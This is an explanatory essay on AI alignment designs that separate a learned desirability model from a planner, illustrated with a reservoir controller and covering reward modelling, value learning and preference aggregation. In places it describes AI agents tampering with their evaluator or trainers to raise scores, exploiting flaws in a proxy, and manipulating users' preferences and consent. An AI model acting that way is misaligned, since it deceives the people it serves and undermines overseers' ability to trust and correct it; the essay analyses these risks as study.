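# Learning Which States of the World People Want, and Keeping That Judgement Separate from the AI That Acts

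## The design and its parts

In most AI systems now in use, training has built the basis for choosing actions into the same network that acts, where it is hard to extract and examine. A different design separates the two. One component scores possible states of the world by how desirable people would find them, and another looks for actions that lead to high-scoring states. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have discussed versions of this design for more than a decade. They hope that people can test and correct the scoring component without rebuilding the one that acts.

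### One decision at a reservoir

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir above a town and decides every morning how much water to release. The town drinks from the reservoir, fish live in the river below the dam, and the lower streets flood when too much water comes down at once. In state A the reservoir is full and there is no flood. In state B it is half full and the fish are healthy. In state C it is full and the lower town is under water.

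The AI is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. A policy can be a trained network that turns gauge readings directly into a gate setting, but this design uses a longer computation with three components. The world model represents the current state of the world and predicts what an action would lead to. A world state includes facts that nobody observes, such as a crack deep inside the dam. The desirability model is a learned function that takes a world state, or a description or history of one, and returns a number for how desirable people would find it. The planner searches for plans whose predicted outcomes score well.

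One morning a storm is approaching, and the planner has two plans to compare: hold the water, or release half of it today. For holding, the world model predicts a 70% chance that the storm misses and the result is A, and a 30% chance that it hits and the result is C. Releasing leads to B, near enough, whatever the weather does. The desirability model gives A a score of 100, B a score of 80 and C a score of −1000. Holding therefore averages 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−1000) = −230, against 80 for releasing. The planner picks the release, the gates open, and the next morning the whole procedure runs again on new readings. In symbols, the chosen plan is

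$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{s} P(s \mid p)\, U(s),$$

where the world model supplies P, the probability of each state s under plan p, the desirability model supplies the score U, and the planner carries out the search for the maximum.

Because the 30% comes from hydrology and the −1000 from what people care about, engineers can ask which of the two numbers was wrong if the town floods anyway.

### Reward, utility and value

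The sizes of the differences between scores matter, as well as their order. If C scored 60 instead of −1000, the order would still be A, then B, then C, but holding the water would average 88 and be better than releasing it. Holding becomes the better choice once C scores above about 33. A utility function is a scale on which these differences matter, so an agent can rank gambles by their expected score. A desirability model has to be a utility function if a planner is going to use it under uncertainty, so the people who teach it have to say more than which of two outcomes they prefer.

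In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions during training and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In a computer game, the score can serve as the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that ordering food or running a business comes with no such score, and that the real objective is available only through what the user intends. For such tasks, engineers can train a network called a reward model on human judgements so that it can supply the reward. In current practice, reward models usually score pieces of text.

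"Value function" is the term most likely to mislead, because it has little to do with "human values". A value function gives the total future reward that an agent can expect starting from a state. Suppose the reward each second equals one's height in metres. A child at the top of a three-metre slide collects 3 now and almost nothing after sliding down, while a child who stays on a one-metre step collects 10 over ten seconds. The top of the slide therefore has the higher reward now but the lower value. Similarly, a full reservoir just before a storm, with gates too small to drain it in time, is in state A and scores 100 today, but the value function rates it very low.

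The value function also depends on who acts next. The same full reservoir has a higher value under a policy that opens the gates early than under one that never opens them, even though a flood would be equally bad under either. A learned value function therefore mixes a judgement about what is good with a prediction of the agent's own behaviour, and the judgement is hard to recover from the mixture. In practice, a value function can still be used alongside a separate judgement of states, because a planner that looks only a week ahead needs some estimate of what comes after, and a value function can provide one.

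### Where the design came from

The design grew out of problems with goals that people write by hand. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, then build an AI that acts to produce many of them. Soares argued that the AI would get the highest count by manufacturing huge numbers of animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. If the goal requires real humans, the best plan may be to drug them. If it also forbids drugs, the best plan may be to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each added rule blocks one method, but the system still maximises the same count. Similarly, in the reservoir example, C scores exactly as high as A under the goal "keep the reservoir full", and adding "do not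 flood the lower town" still leaves out the fish.

Soares suggested that a system might learn to rate outcomes from labelled examples, just as systems learn to find cats in videos even though nobody can write down a rule that picks them out. Learning the ratings this way is called value learning. He sketched a machine that builds a causal model of its world, uses the model to predict the outcomes of its available actions, rates those outcomes by some method, and carries out the action with the best one. The reservoir controller follows this outline. Hibbard's recogniser was also trained, however, and learning does not help much if someone has already picked the wrong thing to learn. Soares was clear that a training set could omit animatronic figures as easily as a written rule could.

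In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) described the most demanding goal for such a system, which is to infer from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about. The AI would then maximise that function. It could run the reservoir better than any human operator has, whereas a system that imitates people can at best match them.

Leike and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, turned value learning into a research programme for reinforcement learning. They split the problem into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. A reward model learns from a user's feedback on an agent's behaviour, while the agent trains by reinforcement learning on the rewards the model gives. The programme assumes that machines can learn user intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour.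 In the reservoir example, any resident can recognise a flooded street, but hardly any could set the gates. If both assumptions hold, the user does not have to comment on every action, and engineers can plug in a more capable agent later and tell a fault in the reward model from a fault in the policy.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a similar division, though his main concern was making machines capable of learning and planning as efficiently as animals do. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts future states, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task. The cost module outputs a single number, the agent's "discomfort". The actor searches for the sequence of actions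 with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the first action, then repeats the search.

Engineers have long used a cycle of this kind, called model-predictive control, to control machinery. According to Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, the key difference is that the world model in LeCun's design is learned. They say the design also differs from reinforcement learning because the cost function is known, so the system can work out the cost of an action without taking it. This is a considerable advantage at a dam, provided that the world model predicts floods accurately.

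LeCun's actor is a planner, and his cost module has two parts that correspond to the value function and the desirability model, with the sign reversed because low cost is good. One part is a trainable critic that predicts future costs, which makes it a kind of value function. The other is the intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and covers such things as damage to the agent and breaches of built-in constraints. It only partly resembles the desirability model, because none of it is learned from the townspeople. Dawid and LeCun compare it to pain and hunger, and in their account culture and other people influence the agent through the critic. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, as its advocates suggest, but only if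 someone solves a hard technical problem that centres on the intrinsic cost.

Some working planners in this line are still very simple. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to cross a room through a door in a wall or find its way through a small maze. The agent planned by predicting future states and scoring each by its estimated distance from the goal. The best variant succeeded in 71% of trials in one version of the wall task, 96% in another, and 63% of mazes. A model that learned only to predict succeeded in 55%, 89% and 54%. This is evidence that better scores lead to better plans. The experimenters supplied the goals, so the study did not test whether a machine can learn what people want.

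### Scoring plans and training on scores

LeCun's architecture and the programme of Leike and colleagues both keep an evaluator, meaning a component that scores outcomes or actions but does not choose them. They differ in when the evaluator does its work. LeCun's planner consults the cost module whenever it deliberates. In the other scheme the reward model shapes a policy during training, and afterwards the policy can act without it. (LeCun's design has room for this too: slides by LeCun (2022) include a fast mode in which a policy module picks an action reactively, with no search.)

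Developers of language models usually take the training route. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Users often get the resulting model, which usually acts without the reward model. In the newer training on mathematics and code, where developers now concentrate much of their effort, an automatic check of the answer often replaces the reward model.

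A single learned reward can serve either way, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) sets out both uses. Its reward comes from a network that learns to tell human demonstrations from the model's own responses. At run time the system draws a set C of candidate responses to a prompt x and returns the one with the highest reward:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in C} r(x, y).$$

In training, the same kind of reward changes the policy π itself:

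$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

The run-time method is known as best-of-N. Researchers often use it as a baseline for comparing training methods, but *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, classes it as a way of using more computation at run time, because it leaves the generating model's weights unchanged. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), covers more elaborate searches of the same kind and reports that they can bring a small model to about the accuracy of a large one. These methods are the closest to the reservoir design in ordinary use, but they lack its world model. At the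 dam, best-of-N would draft ten release schedules and score the text of each, whereas the full design predicts what each schedule would do to the river and scores that prediction.

The choice of route matters when circumstances change. Suppose the town builds a school on the flood plain, making C much worse. With scoring at run time, engineers update the desirability model, and the next morning's decision reflects the change. A policy trained on the old scores continues as before until someone retrains it. But searching and scoring at run time require computation for every decision, and each morning's search may find a plan that the desirability model scores wrongly.

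### The two claims

The case for the design depends on two claims. The first is that a machine can learn desirability well enough. This is close to the first assumption of Leike and colleagues, who find theirs reasonable because most humans learn what others intend and because machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts. How accurate the learned score must be depends on how hard the planner searches, because the score is a proxy for what people want. A desirability model may be right about a thousand ordinary release schedules and badly wrong about a strange one, and a search for high scores tends to find the strange one. Pushing a proxy past the point where the real thing stops improving is called over-optimisation. Shah adds that learning a utility function would suffice for safety only with unlimited data and computing power. In practice, a system might act on the function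 before the learning has settled, or meet conditions in which the function no longer holds.

The second claim is that keeping this judgement separate from the agent makes the whole system safer. Leike and colleagues argue that whoever understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. They also describe a "reward-result gap", in which an agent receives exactly the right rewards but still behaves wrongly because training stalled or it explored too little. A separate evaluator also gives the agent something to tamper with. The agent may be able to raise its score by changing the evaluator, its inputs or the people who train it, which can be easier than achieving the intended result.

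Either claim could be true without the other. The town might have an excellent desirability model but gain nothing from keeping it separate, if a policy trained on it ran the dam just as well. Separation could also be worthwhile with a mediocre model, because the engineers could find the bad score for state C before the storm came.

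## Choosing what is scored and by whose standards

Before engineers can teach a machine to assign scores, they have to decide what kind of thing it will score and whose judgement the scores should match. Mistakes at this stage are hard to find later because the training data will contain them too.

### States, histories and descriptions

So far the reservoir controller has scored the state of the world at a single time. Two cases test whether that is enough. In the first, a family's farm on the flood plain is empty by spring, so the controller can use the field as a spillway. The family may have sold willingly at a fair price, or the operators may have flooded the field every week until the family gave up and took the same price. In the second, an operator promises a dying farmer, with nobody else listening, to keep water off the orchard for a year. The farmer dies, the orchard floods for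 one night, and by summer the trees look the same as they would have without the flood.

A defender of scoring states can answer part of the first case. A world state includes people's memories, so a rich enough desirability model could mark down a state in which the family remembers being pressured to leave. But it would be marking down the memory rather than the pressure, and the score would recover if the family forgot. The broken promise leaves no trace in the end state, so anyone who thinks the operator did wrong has to score a history, meaning the sequence of states and actions that led to the present. Some people think a broken promise that leaves no trace harms nobody, and they can give both histories the same score. Scoring only end states assumes they are right.

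Perhaps the controller could score each moment and add up the scores, as reinforcement learning does with reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined which tasks such sums can express when the reward is Markov, meaning that it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They defined a task in three ways (as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories) and proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

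A small example at the dam shows how this happens. People who fish downstream can adapt to a morning release or an evening release, as long as the hour is the same on Saturday and Sunday. Write m₁ and e₁ for the rewards of a morning and an evening release on Saturday, and m₂ and e₂ for Sunday. The two consistent schedules and the two mixed ones then earn the same total:

$$(m_1 + m_2) + (e_1 + e_2) = (m_1 + e_2) + (e_1 + m_2).$$

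So no choice of the four numbers can put both good schedules above both bad ones unless Sunday's state includes a record of what happened on Saturday.

Scoring whole histories removes the difficulty but requires much more data. If the controller distinguishes ten water levels and records one a day, it has ten states to score, but ten million possible histories of a week and 10³⁰ of a thirty-day month. People can judge only a tiny fraction of these. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubted that general history-based rewards are a sensible target for learning. Keeping track of only a few facts about the past, such as whether the family agreed to sell and which promises are still open, requires less data. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest reward machines for preferences that extend over time. A reward machine is a small automaton that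 tracks which stage a task has reached and assigns rewards accordingly. Someone still has to choose which facts it tracks, so people write a little of the goal by hand, which value learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

Histories also omit what would have happened. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one of Abel's counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so every Markov reward values them equally. For example, two controllers might behave identically all year, although one would have flooded the lower town if a gate had jammed. This matters less at a real dam, where gates do sometimes jam and the expected scores therefore differ. Consent is a harder case, because whether the family consented depends partly on what the operators would have done if the family had refused. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers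 "modal" tasks of this sort, which depend on what could have happened as well as on what did.

The remaining candidate is a written description, which a language model can read. One line ("the family sold after eight weeks of flooding") conveys the part of the history that matters, and raters can judge it in seconds. But the writer chooses what to include. "The release saved forty houses" and "the release killed the trout" may both be true of the same night, and such framing is known to shift people's choices. A description also fits many different situations, so it is unclear at first what its score refers to.

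### How desirable is "the reservoir is full"?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a precise answer to that last question. On his account, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is given that the proposition holds:

$$\mathrm{des}(X) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid X)\,\mathrm{des}(s).$$

"The reservoir is full" is true in state A, which scores 100, and in state C, which scores −1000. In a calm week with a 1% chance of flooding, its desirability is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1000) = 89, slightly above the half-full state B, which scores 80. On the morning of the storm, when the chance of flooding is 30%, its desirability is −230, even though the townspeople's views about floods and fish haven't changed.

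A resident who scores that sentence therefore has to supply the probabilities, so the score mixes what the resident cares about with what the resident believes about dams. The design was attractive because it kept these separate, using hydrology for the predictions and the townspeople's judgements for the values. The engineers can reduce this mixing by asking residents to score more detailed descriptions (full, no flood, dam sound) and leaving the averaging to the world model.

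Jeffrey's number also measures how welcome a piece of news would be, which can differ from how good it would be to make that news true. For example, news that the operators have sounded the flood siren is bad because it suggests a flood is likely, even though sounding the siren in a storm is the right thing to do. Decision theorists disagree about how far news value should guide choice in stranger cases, but a planner at a dam clearly needs the probabilities of what its action would cause.

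This averaging depends on how far apart the scores are, and a gamble is one way to measure that. Suppose the engineers score a full reservoir (A) at 100 and a half-full one (B) at 80, then ask residents the highest chance of a flood (C) they would accept to have A instead of B. If residents answer one in 55, then 80 = (54/55) × 100 + (1/55) × U(C), which gives C a score of −1000. If they answer one in five, C scores 0. Residents giving either answer rank A above B above C, so a ranking alone would not show how much they disagree about the flood.

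John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a scale exists for anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy four axioms. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so doubling every score or adding 50 to each doesn't change any of that person's decisions. But the lack of a common scale is a serious problem when engineers want to add up several people's scores.

### Present wants, informed wants and wants on reflection

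Suppose a resident wants to keep the reservoir full for the summer and does not know about the crack deep inside the dam. That is the resident's present want. If the resident knew about the crack, they would want to let some water out, which is their informed want. After a year of thinking about it, the resident might also decide that the trout matter for their own sake.

Present wants are easy to study because one can ask people about them or watch what people do. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives reasons to doubt that they define value. In a task called "Less Is More", children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Taken at face value, their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats. An addict may desire a drug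 and also desire to be rid of that desire. Wanting and liking depend on distinct processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without the other. Sotala tentatively proposes that values are concepts that people associate with past rewards and that carry a positive or negative feeling. On this view, a learner should give more weight to what people like than to what they only crave.

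The design already removes some of the need to inform people. If a resident scores "full and no flood" at 100 and "flood" at −1000, the world model accounts for the crack, and the planner acts on it without asking the resident to imagine it. But some information also changes what people care about. A resident who has seen a river full of dead fish may score B differently, and no correction to the hydrology will reproduce that change.

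New situations call for deeper reflection on why people hold their preferences. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once gave landowners everything above their land, without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, partly because every transcontinental flight would otherwise have led to countless trespass suits. Reaching this answer required some understanding of why people had wanted to own the air over their fields, which a list of landowners' past preferences would not have provided.

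Eliezer Yudkowsky carried idealisation furthest in 2004 with "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, where those wishes converged. Nobody can observe the result. People may also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they consider first, so whoever designs the process of reflection has some influence over its outcome. A more idealised standard guards better against present mistakes but is harder to check. For a dam, informed wants seem enough, provided that the town can change its mind later. The case for a more idealised standard is stronger for a system with influence over everything.

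### Armstrong's synthesis

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has worked out a plan between asking people what they want and idealising them. It aims to build a utility function for one person, at roughly one time, from that person's own conflicting wants. Armstrong starts with the person's mental states because behaviour alone cannot determine what someone prefers. The same actions are consistent with many combinations of goals and kinds of irrationality.

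The procedure starts from partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison, within someone's mental picture of the world, between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has a weight for its intensity. People hold only a few of them in mind at any moment, so the procedure would also count the answers they would give to hypothetical questions, kept short so that asking does not create the preference. It would then extend each partial preference to cover all situations, put them on a common scale and add them up by weight. Preferences about one's own identity might combine differently from preferences about the world. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, raise or lower the weights of the others.

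Suppose a resident prefers a full reservoir to a half-full one, with weight 2, and living trout to dead ones, with weight 1. If the town can have either a full reservoir or living trout, but not both, the full reservoir scores higher, by 2 to 1. But the resident also wishes to be less selfish, and this meta-preference triples the weight of the trout. The half-full reservoir with living trout now scores higher, by 3 to 2.

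The utility function may refer to histories, since people have preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead. Armstrong would correct wants that rest on factual errors but not wants that are merely nasty, so a bigot's utility function would still be bigoted. The plan does not cover combining several people's functions, but he suggests removing the wish to harm others before anyone tries it.

Most of the difficulty lies in extending a partial preference to every situation. Someone may value the existence of happy minds but have no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains one. Armstrong has conceded that standard machine learning cannot yet do this, and he attributes the difficulty to connecting mental symbols to the world. The finished function also cannot be checked against anything, since on this view the procedure constructs a person's overall preferences rather than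 discovering them. Armstrong's main defence is that a rough synthesis may be good enough. If most people's partial preferences clearly condemn a world of total loneliness, then even a poor approximation should avoid it. This is plausible for gross disasters, but less reassuring if a planner searches hard for the places where the approximation goes wrong.

### Adding up a town

Suppose a hundred residents choose between A and B. Sixty prefer A by 1 point each, and forty prefer B by 5 points each. A wins a majority vote, but B has the higher total, 200 points to 60.

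The sum depends on a point meaning the same thing to everyone, and the individual scales have no common unit, even though the sum looks more humane here. If the forty had used numbers a fifth as large, A would win by 60 to 40. A common remedy is to rescale each person's scores to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. With only two outcomes, every resident's scores then differ by 1, and the sum becomes a majority vote again. A sum also rewards exaggeration, since the preference of a resident who reports 50 points instead of 5 counts ten times as much.

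Most reward models learn from comparisons, which don't ask raters for points. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the training data pools raters who differ in ways the model has no information about, which they call hidden context. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The majority gains slightly, and poorer students lose information they badly need. This resembles the town's 60–40 split, except that the raters give no points.

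They proved that the standard method ranks outcomes by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda count of an outcome is the average probability that a rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The method in question is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each outcome y a score r(y) and predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores until each outcome's average predicted win rate equals its actual one:

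$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\,\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\,].$$

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces versions of this identity back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. The 2023 paper added the application to raters whose differences are hidden from the model.

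Borda gives the same result as a majority vote when there are two outcomes, but adding a third can change which of the two ranks higher. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people prefer blue to red. Without green, blue would have won. Similarly, a release schedule that nobody ranks first could determine which of the two schedules people care about wins, and adding near-copies of a losing schedule strengthens the effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many such near-copies. A proposed fix gives less weight to outcomes that have many others close to them, but someone then has to define which outcomes count as close.

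The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a score that can be set independently for each outcome. Real reward models have to generalise from limited comparisons, which can make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank an outcome below one that every rater likes less. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

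Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that Borda counts rank outcomes the same way as average utility when the hidden differences amount to similar, independent noise around every outcome. They also proved that no method can recover average utility from such comparisons in every case. Borda counts tend to underweight extreme feelings, which hurts the poorer students, but the researchers warn that favoring whoever feels most strongly could also be dangerous.

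Their remedy is a model that returns a spread of scores for each outcome. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A standard model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of the new model, which scored each answer by the pessimistic end of its spread, did so for 13%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. At the dam, the engineers could tell from a wide spread for state B that the town is divided. But acting on the pessimistic end comes close to giving any small, angry group a veto.

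A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), measures how much average utility pooling can lose. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. It assumes that people answer more consistently when they care more, so their comparisons carry some information about intensity. In the town, suppose that a resident with a 1-point preference chooses accordingly 73% of the time and one with a 5-point preference 99% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Outcome A then wins only 44% of comparisons, and the pooled data correctly favours B. If everyone's choices were three times as sensitive to preference strength, A would win 57% and the pooled data would wrongly favour it.

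With utilities between 0 and 1, let β measure how decisively people answer. When each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5. A method called Nash learning reaches this limit. Standard training on a reward model has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and one that can grow exponentially once the policy has to stay close to a reference model. These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may fare much better. Nash learning also gets its result by dropping the single score. It looks for a policy, often a lottery over responses, that no rival policy would beat in a vote. A planner that needs a number for each predicted state of the river cannot use it without some redesign.

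Another line of work gives up on finding one answer for everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining diverse preferences is neutral. It draws on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting rules, but grants that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over directly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that serves many overlapping groups of users and comes within the same bound of the best single lottery for each group. On people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This approach suits chatbots and coffee, where each person can have something different, but most of what a desirability model over world states has to judge is shared,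 like the town's only reservoir.

For shared outcomes, better questions look more promising. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. Designers can then optimise whatever combination of those preferences they choose. Response times also give some information about how strong the preferences are. Designers still have to choose the combination, and at present they often do so implicitly, through technical settings. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that changing the loss function used in training changes the voting rule. Reducing each comparison to its majority answer before training, a common cleaning step, produces yet another rule.

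Each rule gives raters different reasons to lie. Voting theorists have known about Borda's weakness here for decades. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for methods under which raters do best by being honest. Its central example is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows their preferences. Few towns would accept that method for deciding how to run a dam.

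### Preferences that move

The discussion so far has treated the values of both the individual and the town as fixed. But people replace old values, acquire new ones and refine those they have, often because they meet something they had never had to judge before. A utility function taken at one date doesn't capture these changes. Armstrong's plan deals with this by fixing a short period. He notes that a shorter period captures passing urges, while a longer one leaves more room for drift and manipulation.

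The AI itself can also change what people want. Suppose the controller lowers the river a little each year. After thirty years few residents remember the trout, and hardly anyone minds their absence. Every year scores well if it is judged by what residents want at the time. The outcome scores very badly by what they wanted in the first year, but that standard would also bind their grandchildren to opinions they have sound reasons to reject. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives a subtler case in which an assistant learns to respect consent, meaning explicit approval. It then becomes part of its users' lives and builds their trust, partly because trusting users are easier to assist. They still give explicit approval, but now to things they would once have refused, so their consent no longer protects their autonomy.

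Scoring histories helps because a history includes how people came to want what they want. The town could accept a change of mind that came from open debate and give a lower score to one that the controller caused. To do this, the town would have to judge which influences are legitimate, and people disagree about that too. The distinction is especially important because an agent that scores well when people are easy to please has an incentive to make them easy to please.

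### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties come from a set of assumptions they call preferentism: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should do so, and that aligning an AI means satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking leaves out the reasons. Some values may also lack a common measure. A resident may be unable to say how many trout equal a flooded cellar, and any number the resident gives may result from the way the question was asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use learned rewards only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. Elsewhere, they think an AI should follow norms that suit its social role and are agreed among the people it affects. An AI controlling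 a dam would aim to act as a good dam operator does, by giving warning before releasing water, complying with the water licence and not flooding homes to improve the fishing.

Spizzirri makes a related case against any fixed target for optimisation. Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, plural values resist a single ranking, and a capable AI changes the world until old categories, such as consent, no longer fit. Each known workaround for one of these problems relies on something that another rules out. Richer data about choices, for example, will still include conflicts that have no resolution. Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to what it governs, but accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded, monitored tools.

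He answers several objections. Appealing to meta-preferences doesn't resolve the conflict, because people disagree about those too. Even if there are objective moral truths, people would still need a way to tell whether a machine had found them. If moral truths come from a procedure of rational construction, as some philosophers hold, somebody has to choose the procedure. Regular retraining helps, but it only replaces one fixed target with a more recent one.

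Armstrong defends giving the AI a utility function without claiming that people have one. He wants one because he expects it to stay stable when a system modifies itself, and because it is easy to move from one system to another. Norms also have to lead to a single decision. Two release plans may both honour the licence, but the gates can be in only one position at a time. Spizzirri raises this problem for methods that keep several objectives separate, since choosing among the remaining options requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human decision. But the town council has the same three ways to choose every time it votes. If the argument counts against a desirability model, it counts against every decision-maker, and it gives no reason to think that role-based norms would fare better.

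The design can also address part of the criticism. A model that scores histories can give a lower score to releasing water without warning, regardless of the water's later effects. It can also return a range instead of a single number, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for values that people cannot fully compare, and the controller can ask the operators whenever the ranges overlap. This is practical at a dam, where operators would answer one question each morning, but not for a system that makes a million decisions a day.

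The demand for permanent openness is harder to accommodate. Spizzirri wants values, and the concepts that express them, to form and change through continuing engagement with people, and leaves open whether anyone can build such a system. Engineers want an evaluator that stays fixed long enough to test. A town that reviews its desirability model every spring, and can overrule it at any time in between, gets only part of what Spizzirri asks for, but it knows which version was running during a flood.

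## Learning desirability from human choices and judgements

Once the town has decided what to score and whose judgement counts, the engineers need data. They can ask residents to choose between outcomes, study what the dam's operators do, ask people to judge situations that have never happened, or examine the condition in which people have left the river and the town. People's wants influence all of this evidence, but none of it contains the scores, so every method also needs an assumption about how wants turn into choices. If that assumption is wrong, the scores can be wrong however much data the engineers collect.

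### Comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, turns the gap between two scores into the chance that outcome i beats outcome j:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Solving for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds that i wins. Suppose residents prefer release schedule X to Y in 80% of comparisons, and Y to Z in 60%. The odds are 4 to 1 and 3 to 2, so the gaps are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. These add up to a gap of ln 6 ≈ 1.79 between X and Z, so residents should prefer X to Z about 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two.

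That prediction can fail. Xing (2026) proved in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that scores can match all the win rates only if the log odds around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero. If residents actually prefer X to Z only 70% of the time, the log odds around the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X add up to 1.39 + 0.41 − 0.85 = 0.95, so no set of scores can match all three win rates. Training will still return the closest fit it can find.

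Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so even a perfect fit cannot show whether the best schedule is good or merely the least bad. If raters only compare options within the same situation, the scores for each situation have their own unknown zero point. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the reward becomes unique only once someone supplies the reward of a reference action. At the dam, residents' comparisons of two releases on the same morning cannot show whether a bad release in a calm week is better than a good one in a storm.

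The size of the gaps is a more serious problem, because it depends on how consistently people answer. Nearly everyone prefers a full reservoir (A) to a flooded town (C). If 99% do, the gap is 4.6, and if 99.9% do, it is 6.9. If everyone does, no finite gap fits best, and the resulting number depends on the training settings. So the score of −1000 that determined the decision on the storm morning could not have come from comparisons of sure outcomes. The engineers need comparisons of gambles, or a fixed point of reference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a model that gives each response a mean score and a spread. Comparisons don't determine the model's zero or unit, but asking whether each response clears two fixed thresholds determines both. At the dam, the two questions might be "Is this tolerable?" and "Is this good?"

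A win rate near 50% is also ambiguous. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to compare because they are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Residents who compare photographs of two full reservoirs, one with a crack deep inside its dam, will split about evenly. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices would assign the two reservoirs nearly equal values, as if the residents barely cared about the crack.

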